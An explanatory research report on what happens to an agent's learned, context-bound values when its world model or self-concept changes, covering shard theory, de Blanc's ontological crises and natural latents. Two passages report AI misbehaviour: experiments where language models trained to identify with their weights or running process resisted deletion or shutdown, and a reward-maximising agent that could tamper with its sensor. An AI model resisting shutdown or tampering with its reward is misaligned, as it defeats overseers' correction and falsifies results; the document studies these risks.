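# What happens to context-bound learned values when an agent's world model changes

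## Learned values and the concepts they depend on

A learning agent, whether a child, a rat or an artificial neural network, learns from experience what to expect of the world and comes to care about some of what it finds there. What it can care about depends on its concepts, since nobody can want to look after their family or stay out of debt without some concept of a family or a debt. But children replace their concepts as they grow up, scientists replace theirs when a theory fails, and an AI system that keeps learning may do the same. This report is about what then happens to values, particularly context-bound values, whose influence or content depends on situations or concepts familiar from the agent's training.

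### World models and ontologies

An agent's world model is the part that predicts what will happen, together with the concepts it uses to predict. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to learned simulators, to video generators and to models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decision-making.

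In the formalism Zhu uses, the environment is in some state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The agent usually sees only part of the state, so it must rely on its history of observations and actions. A world model approximates some part of this process. A weather model, for example, includes only the features of the atmosphere that matter for forecasting. Two models of the same environment can represent different parts of it at different levels of abstraction.

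An ontology is the set of concepts a world model uses to represent the world. Two programs can always make the same predictions about what a chess game will look like on a screen and still have different ontologies, if one represents the game as pieces and squares and the other as a changing pattern of pixels.

An agent that has no separate component for prediction, and simply learns which action suits which situation, may still have an ontology that can change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model if its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best achievable performance, stays below a bound across a wide enough range of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a chosen state. Someone who knows the agent's goals and choices can reconstruct that model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial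 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the original proof's assumption that the agent observes its environment fully, and shows that less general agents also carry enough information for the reconstruction. These results do not settle which concepts an agent uses, because the mathematics starts from an environment that the theorist has already described. But they suggest that a flexible agent has a world model whether or not anyone built one in.

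### Changing a belief and changing a concept

Most learning doesn't change the learner's ontology. Some schoolchildren believe that the heart puts oxygen into the blood, and telling them that the lungs do it is often enough to correct them. *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, by the psychologist Michelene Chi (2008), reports a study in which 12 eighth-graders together held 31 stable false beliefs about the circulatory system. They corrected 71% of these after reading a text that directly refuted them. The pupils kept their concepts of heart, lung and blood and changed only their beliefs about how these are connected.

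Carey (2000) argues in *Science Education as Conceptual Change* that a preschool child who insists that cars are alive has a different concept of life from an adult's, and that the belief is true given that concept. On her account, the concept belongs to a theory in which animals are above all things that behave, and people are the standard case. By about the age of ten (later work puts it nearer seven or eight), the child has built another theory, about life cycles and how bodies keep themselves going, and groups animals and plants together as living things for the first time. This is an ontology shift, meaning a change in the concepts themselves rather than in beliefs stated with the same concepts.

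Contradiction is much less effective here. Chi's example is the belief that a thrown object contains an internal force. Pupils keep this belief even after they are told it is false or taught the equation that relates force to mass and acceleration.

Carey describes several ways a concept can change. It can divide, as when the child's "not alive" separates into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent, or when "family" separates into biological family and social family. Two concepts can merge, as animal and plant do. The core of a concept can also change. Children first understand a baby as a small, helpless animal, and later as an offspring, which explains why it is small and helpless. She adds that many of these differences are matters of degree, so some cases will not be clearly either a new belief or a new concept.

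Goals adapt easily to new beliefs, but only while those beliefs share concepts with the goal. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps will start to stretch. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats this capacity to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, and uses it to separate goals from habits. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and a rat soon stops running to the old spot, that is evidence that the rat had a goal, whereas a rat that keeps running there has a habit. The runner can use the fact about stretching because it is about injury, which is the concept in the goal. If the runner's picture of the body changed so much that "injury" no longer referred to anything in it, it would be unclear how to pursue the goal, however much the runner knew.

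### Shard theory

Shard theory is an account of how an agent acquires values. Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, set it out in 2022. They wrote about people in order to learn about AI systems trained with reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal shapes behaviour.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes reward as an event during training. When it arrives, the learning process strengthens whatever computations led to it, making them more likely to run again in similar circumstances. Working out which computations to strengthen is called credit assignment, and it can be quite crude. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash, for example, strengthens its routines for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away. Turner therefore rejects the idea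 that a trained agent wants reward or that the reward function becomes its goal, though he allows that some weaker interest in reward may develop alongside these routines.

The theory's running example is a baby with a pouch of juice. She sips, the sugar triggers an innate reward, and the reward strengthens a simple reflex to reach for a pouch in plain view. Later, when she has a rough world model of the room, she turns around, sees the juice that her world model located behind her, and grabs it. The reward now strengthens turning around *when she believes there is juice behind her*, so her behaviour now depends on a concept in her world model. After many such episodes, she has a set of dispositions that steer her towards juice, some of which are simple reflexes while others can use planning.

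Turner and Pope call such a bundle a shard, meaning a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. Its activation context is the set of conditions, as the agent represents them, under which it has this influence, so a juice pouch that the baby doesn't know about activates nothing. The shard is about juice rather than the sensation of reward because the computations that ran just before the sugar arrived used the juice concept, and credit assignment strengthened those computations.

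Other rewards build other shards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which acts as a reward and strengthens the thoughts that preceded it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. An agent with a varied history therefore ends up with many influences on its decisions and no single goal behind them. Turner and Pope speak metaphorically of shards "bidding" for plans. They mean that an active juice-shard makes the agent more likely to adopt a plan that its world model predicts will lead to juice. They do not mean that shards are small agents, each with its own view of the world.

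This use of the word "value" is broad enough to cover a liking for doughnuts as well as a concern for justice. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope suggested that people's values show in two ways, in how they rank the plans they consider and in which plans occur to them at all. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of the fire brigade, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although the explosion would also get her out.

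Turner illustrates how a shard works by imagining that he wants pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. Suppose he is about to leave the house and will pass the bag on his way to the door. If he considers only what he wants now, he will wrongly predict that he will leave without eating any. To predict his behaviour correctly, he has to learn that passing the bag will activate his desire for pretzels.

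An agent that can learn this about itself is beginning to reflect, which means reasoning about its own values, concepts and decision-making and being able to revise them. Once Turner foresaw the pretzels, he could take another route or move the bag. Pope observes that people welcome some changes to themselves and resist others: nobody would mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but most people want to stay good.

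It is unclear how far shard theory holds for humans. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context fits what researchers know about conditioning but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local. If so, human values could depend less on circumstances than the pretzel case suggests. Innate drives are also difficult for the theory to explain. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water, which a history of reward does not readily explain. Shard theory is probably at best a partial account of human values, but the question below requires only that some learned values work this way.

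### The question

The problem of carrying values across an ontology shift is older than shard theory. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, posed it for an agent with one explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state the agent can conceive of. The utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the agent's original ontology. When the agent adopts a more accurate ontology, O₁, it thinks in states of O₁, but U is defined only for states of O₀. Without a way to connect the two ontologies, the agent cannot tell a good outcome from a bad one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

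His example is an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The goal doesn't specify what the agent should do after that change.

One way to avoid this problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for those effects. He preferred to translate the utility function and offered a first method for doing so. He also remarked that people go through such crises and suggested studying how they cope.

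His agent is an easier case in some respects, because it has a single value that a programmer wrote down and that always applies. Shard theory describes agents with many values, which are learned and active only in certain contexts.

If an agent has many values, a single ontology shift may disable one and leave another unchanged. The agent's choices depend on the relative weights of its active shards, so losing one changes the effect of the rest.

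No one has written the values down either. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner considers a designer who wants an AI to value trees and plans to supply a utility function that counts the trees in the AI's learned world model. Before training, the designer doesn't know which circuits will encode "tree", or how. A shard that forms around the concept during training is no easier to interpret. Anyone trying to translate the AI's values into a new world model therefore has no utility function to start from, only a set of dispositions that use certain concepts.

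Activation contexts raise a difficulty that does not arise for de Blanc's agent. An activation context consists of conditions as the agent represents them in its ontology, so a change of concepts can alter when a value operates as well as what it is about. Someone who came to see a bag of pretzels as salt and refined flour might find that walking past it no longer triggered a desire to eat them. Turner has told a hopeful story about an AI that keeps valuing diamonds as it grows more intelligent, but considers it an open problem whether a wish to be near diamonds would still activate once the AI discovered that it was running on a server farm and had no single body.

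Broadly, three things can happen to such values. Carey's findings about children can illustrate them, though she studied concepts rather than values. A four-year-old girl might be kind to animals, put her family first and refuse to damage anything she thinks of as alive. By the age of ten, she has the new theory of living things.

Her kindness to animals may *extend*. Every dog and bird she cared about is still an animal, and when she learns that coral is an animal too, she comes to care about it as well. Her earlier judgments stay the same, and it is clear how the value applies to new cases.

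Her loyalty to her family may *split*. In the household where she learned this value, her biological and social family were the same people, but she now distinguishes between the two. Then she learns of a half-brother she has never met, and her parents adopt a boy who is not a blood relation. She now has two versions of the value, which agreed about everyone she knew at four but disagree about the half-brother and the adopted boy.

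An agent who is reluctant to damage living things might once have thought that cars were alive and plants were not, and now believe the reverse. Her reluctance may undergo *redefinition*, in which a value attaches to the concept the agent now favours, even where this overturns old verdicts. She would then stop minding when cars are scrapped and start minding when trees are felled.

All of this could happen to the same girl within a few years. Each of her values depends on its own concepts and contexts, so we can't reliably predict what will happen to one from what happened to another.

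## What a value can be bound to, and which changes disturb it

When an agent's world model changes, the effect on a value depends on which parts of the model the value relies on and whether those parts changed.

### Activation context, content and viewpoint

A value can depend on its activation context, which determines when it influences decisions. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI with several related values that are active at different times. The AI wants to acquire diamonds in most situations, to be near them when it can easily bring some close, to see them when they are near, and to produce them when it has the materials and technology. It also wants to win video games, but only while it is playing one. Activation comes in degrees. Turner expects that in a neural network, the more strongly the AI represents a diamond as nearby, the more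 strongly the value will push it to approach.

A value also has content, meaning the concept it steers towards. To identify the content, we can suppose the value is fully active and ask what would satisfy it. All four of the AI's diamond values have the concept of a diamond in their content, so a change in that concept could affect all four. The concepts in a value's activation context may be quite different from those in its content. Someone might feel an urge to phone their mother whenever they smell cinnamon, and a change in how they classify smells could end the urge without changing how they think of their mother.

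Some values also depend on a viewpoint, because they involve terms such as "near me", "my children" or "now", which refer to different things depending on who has the value, where and when. Two AIs that want more diamonds to exist want the same thing, whereas two AIs that each want to be near diamonds may fight over one stone. A commenter on Turner's story thought this difference mattered for the training Turner proposed, which rewards the AI for approaching diamonds but doesn't clearly reward making new ones. The commenter worried that the AI might even come to dislike the existence of distant diamonds, and suggested rewarding the total amount of diamond in the environment instead, which would take the viewpoint out of the goal.

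A single value can depend on context in all of these ways. Suppose a mother takes her daughter's hand whenever there is traffic nearby. The traffic is part of the activation context, and the child's safety is the content. The mother's viewpoint enters both, since she is concerned with *her* daughter's safety and only traffic near the two of them makes her take the child's hand.

### Four kinds of change

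In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo distinguishes two kinds of shift in a world model. An "ontic" shift is an ordinary change of belief about whether a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido. In an "ontological" shift, the agent starts or stops believing in a whole class of things, or radically changes its view of their basic structure. For example, it might decide that there are no such things as dogs.

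In *Technical model refinement formalism*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a model by its features, the environments it covers and the probabilities it assigns. Refining a model roughly means moving to one that covers the old cases and does at least as well on them. Some of his examples of refinement leave the features unchanged. For instance, a physicist who extends Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the rest of the solar system uses the same concepts in more places. Only changes that add or rework features alter the ontology.

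Some new features are easy to ignore. In Armstrong's example, an astronomer models non-colliding planets without rotation, then adds a little rotation. The old predictions hold whatever the rotation is, so someone who cares only about where a planet will be next year can ignore it. Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics is different, because knowing an object's charge can change the prediction of where it will go. Someone who cares where a metal ball ends up may now have to care about its charge.

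For the purposes of this report, it is useful to separate four kinds of change.

An agent may draw *finer distinctions* between things it used to treat alike. A chemist who moves from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation stops treating all gases as the same, but can still talk about gases in general.

An agent may *replace a concept*, so that nothing in its new world model corresponds to the old concept. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent whose goal includes a specification of objects, which the agent must match to structures in the world model it learns. If nothing in the model fits the specification, the agent either fails or keeps searching its environment for something that does. The same problem arises in de Blanc's example when the agent's physics no longer includes atoms.

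An agent may adopt a *new level of abstraction*, which gives it another description of the same things. Del Rivo points out that a chess player sees a pawn where someone else would see a piece of wood. Both descriptions are correct and an agent can keep both, so the effect on its values depends on which one it uses to make a decision. It won't always use the most accurate one, because that can take far more work, as it would to calculate a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics instead of classical mechanics.

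Finally, an agent may make a *discovery about itself*, such as learning that it was wrong about its body, its location or how many copies of it exist. This need not be an ontology shift, since an AI might have had good concepts of robots and servers and only been wrong about which of them it was. In Del Rivo's terms that would be closer to an ontic shift, but it can disturb a value that depends on viewpoint as badly as losing a concept would.

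The table gives an example of how each change might affect each way of depending on context.

| Change | Activation context | Content | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer distinctions | A man who relaxes among friends starts to distinguish friends from colleagues, and is tense at the office party | A girl who is loyal to her family starts to distinguish biological from social family | A man who is loyal to "my people" starts to distinguish those who share his language from those who share his nationality |
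| Replaced concept | A villager who lowers her voice wherever she thinks spirits live stops believing in spirits | A villager who wants to please the spirits stops believing in them | A man who wants to save his soul stops believing in souls |
| New level of abstraction | A surgeon thinks of a wound as tissue and blood vessels, and doesn't feel her usual horror | A doctor who wants her patients to recover moves to public health, where her model contains only rates of disease | A hiker who wants to reach the nearest shelter looks at a map that shows every shelter but not where he is |
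| Discovery about itself | A man who is careful not to infect people when he is ill learns that he carries a disease without symptoms | Usually no effect: a wish for clean rivers doesn't depend on who has it | A robot that wants to be near diamonds learns that it is running on distant servers |

The same change affects the two villagers' values differently. The villager who used to lower her voice still knows what it is to be quiet, so another trigger, such as entering a library, could make her lower it again. No trigger could help the villager who wanted to please the spirits. She no longer believes that anything could count as pleasing them, so her value would need new content.

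The surgeon's horror of wounds may be only temporarily inactive. When she sees her own son bleeding, she will probably think of him as a person and feel it again. The hiker's problem is different. A more detailed map would not help him, because he lacks a fact about himself, which point on the map is "here", and no amount of impersonal detail can supply it. A more accurate world model can therefore leave an agent unable to apply a viewpoint-dependent value, even if the model contains everything the value is about.

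Del Rivo thinks that once an AI has learned to pick out ordinary perceptible things, such as dogs, tables and people, it probably won't switch to alien concepts for them as it becomes more capable. There may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than to use the features people use. He expects much more change in theoretical concepts, since people have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of fundamental physics but not their concept of a dog. He also expects advanced AIs to invent many specialised concepts for new purposes, as people did when they invented chess. These arguments are informal, but they suggest that a value about diamonds as things one can see and hold is safer than a value about a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. An AI's concept of itself may be less secure than either, as Turner's example illustrates.

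### The robot on the server farm

The AI in Turner's story learns to move around in a robot body and gets a reward when it comes near a diamond, so it may think of itself as a robot until it finds out about the server farm. Turner left open whether its wish to be near diamonds would still activate after that. He expected more thinking to resolve this, but one commenter considered it among the hardest of his open questions.

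The answer depends on what the AI comes to mean by "near me". After its discovery, it might still treat the robot's position as its own, just as people who learn that they think with their brains still regard a cup beside their hand as close to them. Its value would then carry over to its new world model, and its behaviour would not change.

The AI might instead decide that it is located where the servers are. A diamond in the robot's hand would then be far away, and one in the server room would be close. This would be a redefinition, since the AI would reject judgments it used to make. If the servers were in several buildings, the value could also split, because being near one server and being near most of them are different aims. The AI had no reason to distinguish them while it thought it had a single body. Or it might conclude that it has no location, in which case no diamond could be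 near it and the value might never activate.

The effect also depends on what information the value uses. Turner suggests that early training would produce something like the rule "if you see a diamond, move towards it". A rule that relies only on what the camera shows would keep working whatever the AI came to believe about itself, but any part of the value that relies on the AI's estimate of its own location could be disrupted. After the discovery, the robot might still walk up to a diamond it can see but no longer plan to visit one in the next room.

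If a value becomes less active, behaviour can change a great deal even though the AI cares about everything as strongly as before. For example, suppose a value's influence on a decision is its strength multiplied by its activation, where strength is what training has built up and activation runs from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Value | Strength | Activation before | Influence before | Activation after | Influence after |
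|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be near diamonds | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Acquire diamonds | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Suppose the AI can either stay beside a diamond or leave to close a deal for a hundred more. Before the discovery it stays, because 2.7 is greater than 1.6. Afterwards it leaves, because 0.3 is less than 1.6. The strengths are still 3 and 2, although someone watching might conclude that the AI had stopped caring about being near diamonds. If it went back to thinking of itself as the robot, its old behaviour would return.

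A less dramatic change would be enough, since the AI's choice flips as soon as the activation of "be near diamonds" falls below 1.6 ÷ 3, or about 0.53. If the discovery reduced both activations by the same proportion, the AI would make the same choice as before. That might happen if acquiring diamonds also came to seem doubtful to it, since acquiring something means making it yours. The choice flips because the discovery affects one value more than the other. Real shards may not combine by multiplication, but the same flip can happen under any rule that gives a value less influence when it is less active.

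However, the strengths may soon change. If reward strengthens the computations that have just run, a value that rarely activates will rarely be reinforced and will weaken relative to competing values. Turner's story also ends with the AI resolving its internal conflicts through a bargain among the shards active at the time, so a value that was inactive then would have no influence on the outcome.

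An AI also has no single obvious answer to what it is. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research that distinguishes six coherent ways to draw the boundaries of an AI's self, including around its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a single running instance, or a character.

Some evidence suggests that the choice among these affects what AI systems do. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) took five open-weight language models and trained separate versions of each to give different answers about what "I" refers to. A version might learn that it was its weights, its current running process, its whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. For each answer, they used 1,200 short training dialogues, filtered to remove any statement of what the model wanted or ought to do.

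The models then received proposals to end one of these things and leave the rest alone. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Those that identified with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The effect was much smaller, at 8 points, for models that identified with their goal. In most cases the models also became more willing to accept changes to things they didn't identify with, so they had not become more resistant in general.

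A second test is closer to the server farm because it concerns an AI that can be in more than one place. Hao and Ho told the models that a maintainer wanted to shut down their current deployment, delete its weights and hand over its work to a replacement. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when the replacement was an identical copy running elsewhere, and 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model.

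These experiments don't show what would happen if an AI discovered something about itself through its own reasoning. Hao and Ho trained the models to accept each answer, and the answers included statements about when the model would "end", which may have encouraged the models to prevent that. The models also only chose between options in written scenarios, and the choices concerned their own survival rather than their distance from anything. But the results suggest that the same event can provoke quite different responses depending on what a model takes itself to be.

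A designer might hope to avoid these problems by defining an AI's goal over its sensory inputs, the option de Blanc rejected. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a way to do this, in which the reward depends only on the sensor readings that the learning system predicts. The system can represent the world in any way it likes, even one that people can't interpret, as long as those readings can be reliably extracted.

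This protects the goal against replaced concepts, but it also ties the goal to a viewpoint, since what counts is the signal that reaches this particular agent. Holtman gives the example of an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips and sends the total to its processor. At first, the agent may see making more paperclips as the only way to raise the count. If its world model becomes accurate enough to include the sensor and its own hardware, it can also consider altering the sensor or writing a larger number directly into its processor. The reward function hasn't changed, but it may now favour very different behaviour. Holtman discusses several ways to make such tampering less attractive, such as capping the reward at the number of paperclips the agent could plausibly produce, but he acknowledges that some risk remains.

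### Unfamiliar inputs with unchanged concepts

An agent can also start behaving strangely even when its concepts and its view of itself have not changed. In an exchange with Armstrong, Holtman gave the example of a program that classifies pictures as cats or dogs. Its training pictures are labelled correctly, but every cat is black and every dog is white, so the program learns to go by colour. When it is then given white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas, it will get many of them wrong, although it is using the same features and probabilities as before. The new pictures are "out of distribution", meaning that they differ from the ones the program was trained on.

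A new environment can reveal a value's content without changing it. Suppose a robot has always approached diamonds in the laboratory, but goes after glass beads on its first day in a new building. It may have been attracted to shiny things all along, in a laboratory where the only shiny things were diamonds. Turner's training plan tries to prevent an AI from learning this broader value by penalising it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects that aren't diamonds.

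Armstrong closely linked out-of-distribution problems to those that arise when a model changes its features. The link is natural in his formalism, which treats a move from a training environment to a broader one as a kind of model change. Holtman thought the link was weak, because going out of distribution happens to an agent, whereas a learning system changes its own features.

This distinction is less clear in practice, as Holtman recognised. He noted that in most deep neural networks the formal set of features never changes, because all learning adjusts the network's parameters. A theorist can describe any system as having fixed features by treating every change as a change in its probabilities. So before we can say that a network has undergone an ontology shift, we have to decide what counts as its concepts, and we may not be able to do that from its design alone.

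Armstrong asked why the distinction was important, since the same methods might work for both situations. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. To keep an agent from going out of distribution, its designers can improve its environment or help it detect when that environment has become unfamiliar, but to prevent a harmful change of features, they would have to modify the learning system. He agreed that once an agent was already in trouble, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching it off. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself when it suspected that it was out of distribution, ideally without being turned off. Holtman thought that uncertainty measures could help prevent many kinds of failure, but warned against expecting them to detect every dangerous situation in advance.

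## When a value can be translated into new concepts

An agent whose concepts have changed may be able to keep an old goal by translating it. De Blanc showed how to do this for two small models, and his example shows why some goals stay intact while others become less precise. More recently, in *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) identified a class of concepts that an agent can count on being able to translate even before it knows what its next world model will be.

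### De Blanc's method

The agent has an old ontology O₀, a new ontology O₁ and a utility function U defined only on the states of O₀. To evaluate a new state, it uses a map φ to find the corresponding old state, then takes that state's utility. The translated goal is therefore the composition U∘φ, which applies φ first and then U. The map runs from new states to old ones because every new state needs a utility, whereas an old state without a counterpart causes no problem.

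De Blanc makes φ stochastic, so that a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states t:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U(t)

To find φ, he assumes both ontologies are finite models of the same kind. Whenever the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state and produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model's matrices have the subscript 0, and the new model's have the subscript 1.

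De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models are nearly identical, φ should match them up almost perfectly. He therefore looks for φ together with a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in a new state, the agent could translate the state into O₀, apply the old model, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same result as the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. For the reverse simulation, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict the same observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

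His measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes follow a distribution P and someone expects them to follow Q, the divergence is the average extra surprise that this mistake causes:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If P makes an observation certain and Q gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. De Blanc treats each model's own predictions as P and the translated ones as Q, then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the sum of all the divergences.

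### Four cells that turn out to be five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept adjusting them to reduce the total divergence. The best of ten runs produced this φ, in which each column shows how a new cell corresponds to the old ones:

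| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal assigns a utility of 1 to the fourth cell and 0 to the others. After translation, the new fifth cell has 1 and the rest have 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. This matches de Blanc's intuition about what the agent should do.

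The goal survives so well because the agent can see when it has reached the goal. In the new fifth cell, the agent is certain to see the right end, and in the old model only the fourth cell gives that observation. Any φ that matched the fifth cell to something else would increase the divergence.

A goal in the middle of the corridor has no such protection. De Blanc didn't try one, but we can calculate the result from his φ. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, its translated goal would assign a utility of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the third, as the second row of the table shows.

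In the old corridor, the second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the second cell is still one step from the left end, but the third cell is now two steps from the right. Both descriptions of the goal had always picked out the same cell in the agent's experience, so φ gives the third cell partial credit. This is a small example of what Stuart Armstrong calls splintering, where a goal has several natural restatements that conflict in new cases.

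Partial credit may not be the right response. The 0.503 measures how well an old cell can stand in for a new one, but the composition U∘φ treats it as the chance of success. It doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty about its location, since the agent may know that it is in the third cell. An agent with this utility function would be almost indifferent between standing in the third cell for certain and tossing a coin to decide between the second and the fourth, though nothing in its original goal implied that it should be.

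### Limits of the method

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also requires that the agent keep the same sensors and possible actions, and that someone can write out both models as matrices. That may be feasible for an ontology a programmer designed, but usually not for one an agent learned.

Mapping to the other ontology and back loses some information even in the corridor. De Blanc noted that this round trip nearly recovers the original state, which is true at the ends. But an agent that starts in the new third cell returns there only 28% of the time, and is more likely to end up in the second cell or the fourth.

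The program also found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small adjustment could improve. If an agent relied on a search like this, its goal after an ontology shift might depend on the random numbers the search started from.

In an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was premature to propose specific algorithms, because choosing an ontology involves so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. Swapping P and Q in the earlier example raises the divergence from 1 bit to infinity, because the prediction then rules out something that happens half the time. De Blanc specified which distribution plays which role, but another measure of closeness could have led to a different φ and therefore a different goal.

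A more basic concern is that the search for φ doesn't use U. It looks for the map that best preserves predictions, so a mismatch between states the agent doesn't care about counts as much as one that decides whether it succeeds. *Extension & Universality* (2015) starts from the goal instead, proposing that an agent should want to change its ontology only in ways that, projected back onto the old ontology, leave the same choices optimal. This is only a sketch, and an agent that followed it strictly might reject a more accurate model because its goal didn't fit. But it is a reasonable test for a translation, and an agent could apply it after accepting the new model as true.

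### Two ways to avoid translating

An agent might not need a translation if its prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence, is rich enough. Some hypothesis stated in the old concepts would then always account for its observations, so it would never have to abandon its original ontology, O₀. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics could explain quantum experiments by supposing that a hidden classical machine produces the results. U would still apply, because the agent would still be thinking in states of O₀.

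However, the goal might no longer be about what its designers had in mind. If the agent believed in the hidden machine, it might try to control the temperature of the machine's parts.

The corridor has a similar problem. Instead of accepting a fifth cell, the agent could decide that there are four cells and that either the second or the third takes two steps to cross. Both hypotheses predict exactly what the five-cell model predicts. But if the agent wants to stand in the second cell, then under the first hypothesis it succeeds in either the second or the third cell of the five-cell model, and under the other it succeeds only in the second. An agent that keeps its old ontology must still decide how the new facts fit into it, and that decision determines what the goal requires.

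The other option, which de Blanc rejected, is to define the goal over sensor readings. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximise the values that arrive in its reward channel. In the corridor, the goal "see the right end" needs no translation because it refers to what the agent senses.

De Blanc objected that such readings are only a proxy for the effects that designers care about. For example, an agent that wants to see the right end could satisfy that goal just as well by looking at a convincing picture of it in the first cell.

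But for a learned model, it is hard to define the goal over anything else. *Ontology identification* considers how to make a version of AIXI maximise diamonds instead of reward. This version predicts its inputs using every program below a certain length and running time. The most successful programs presumably represent the environment somehow, but there is no general rule for finding diamonds or carbon atoms in them. De Blanc's method doesn't help, because it starts from two models whose states are already specified. We would first need a reason to expect the new model to contain anything corresponding to a diamond.

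### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which a new model must contain a counterpart to an old concept. In their setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models contain latent variables, or latents, which the agents don't observe but use to explain what they do observe. Alice might use temperature to explain her observations, while Bob uses something quite different. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

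For an ontology shift, we can think of Alice as the agent before the change and Bob as the same agent after it. A function from Bob's latent to Alice's then has the same role as φ.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide some of their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. They also assume *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of either agent's latent. If X₁ and X₂ are two sets of rolls of a die that may be loaded, the die's bias mediates between them, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one set from the other.

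Alice's latent must also satisfy *redundancy*, meaning that each part of the observations is enough on its own to determine the latent's value. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches from a picture of a red bicycle, you can tell the bicycle's colour from either patch. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee a translation if and only if her latent is natural. Naturalness is enough because, by redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of her latent, so the values computed from them are always equal. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so these two values are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if each has just one possible value. Bob's latent must therefore determine the value of Alice's.

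For the converse, they observe that Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's guarantee must cover that case, so X₁ alone must determine her latent. The same argument applies to X₂, and together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

A concept that fails the conditions may still translate into the ontology an agent adopts. The theorem implies only that the translation would fail for at least one permissible ontology, so the agent can't be sure in advance that the concept will translate.

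One of their examples is a gas at a steady temperature in a closed container. Temperature is an approximate natural latent here because any moderately large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of it, and the detailed motions in two well-separated chunks are nearly independent once we know it. This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent. If its goal is about the quantity that can be estimated from any such chunk, and not about the motion of atoms, the agent can recover the temperature from any new physics that explains why the estimates match.

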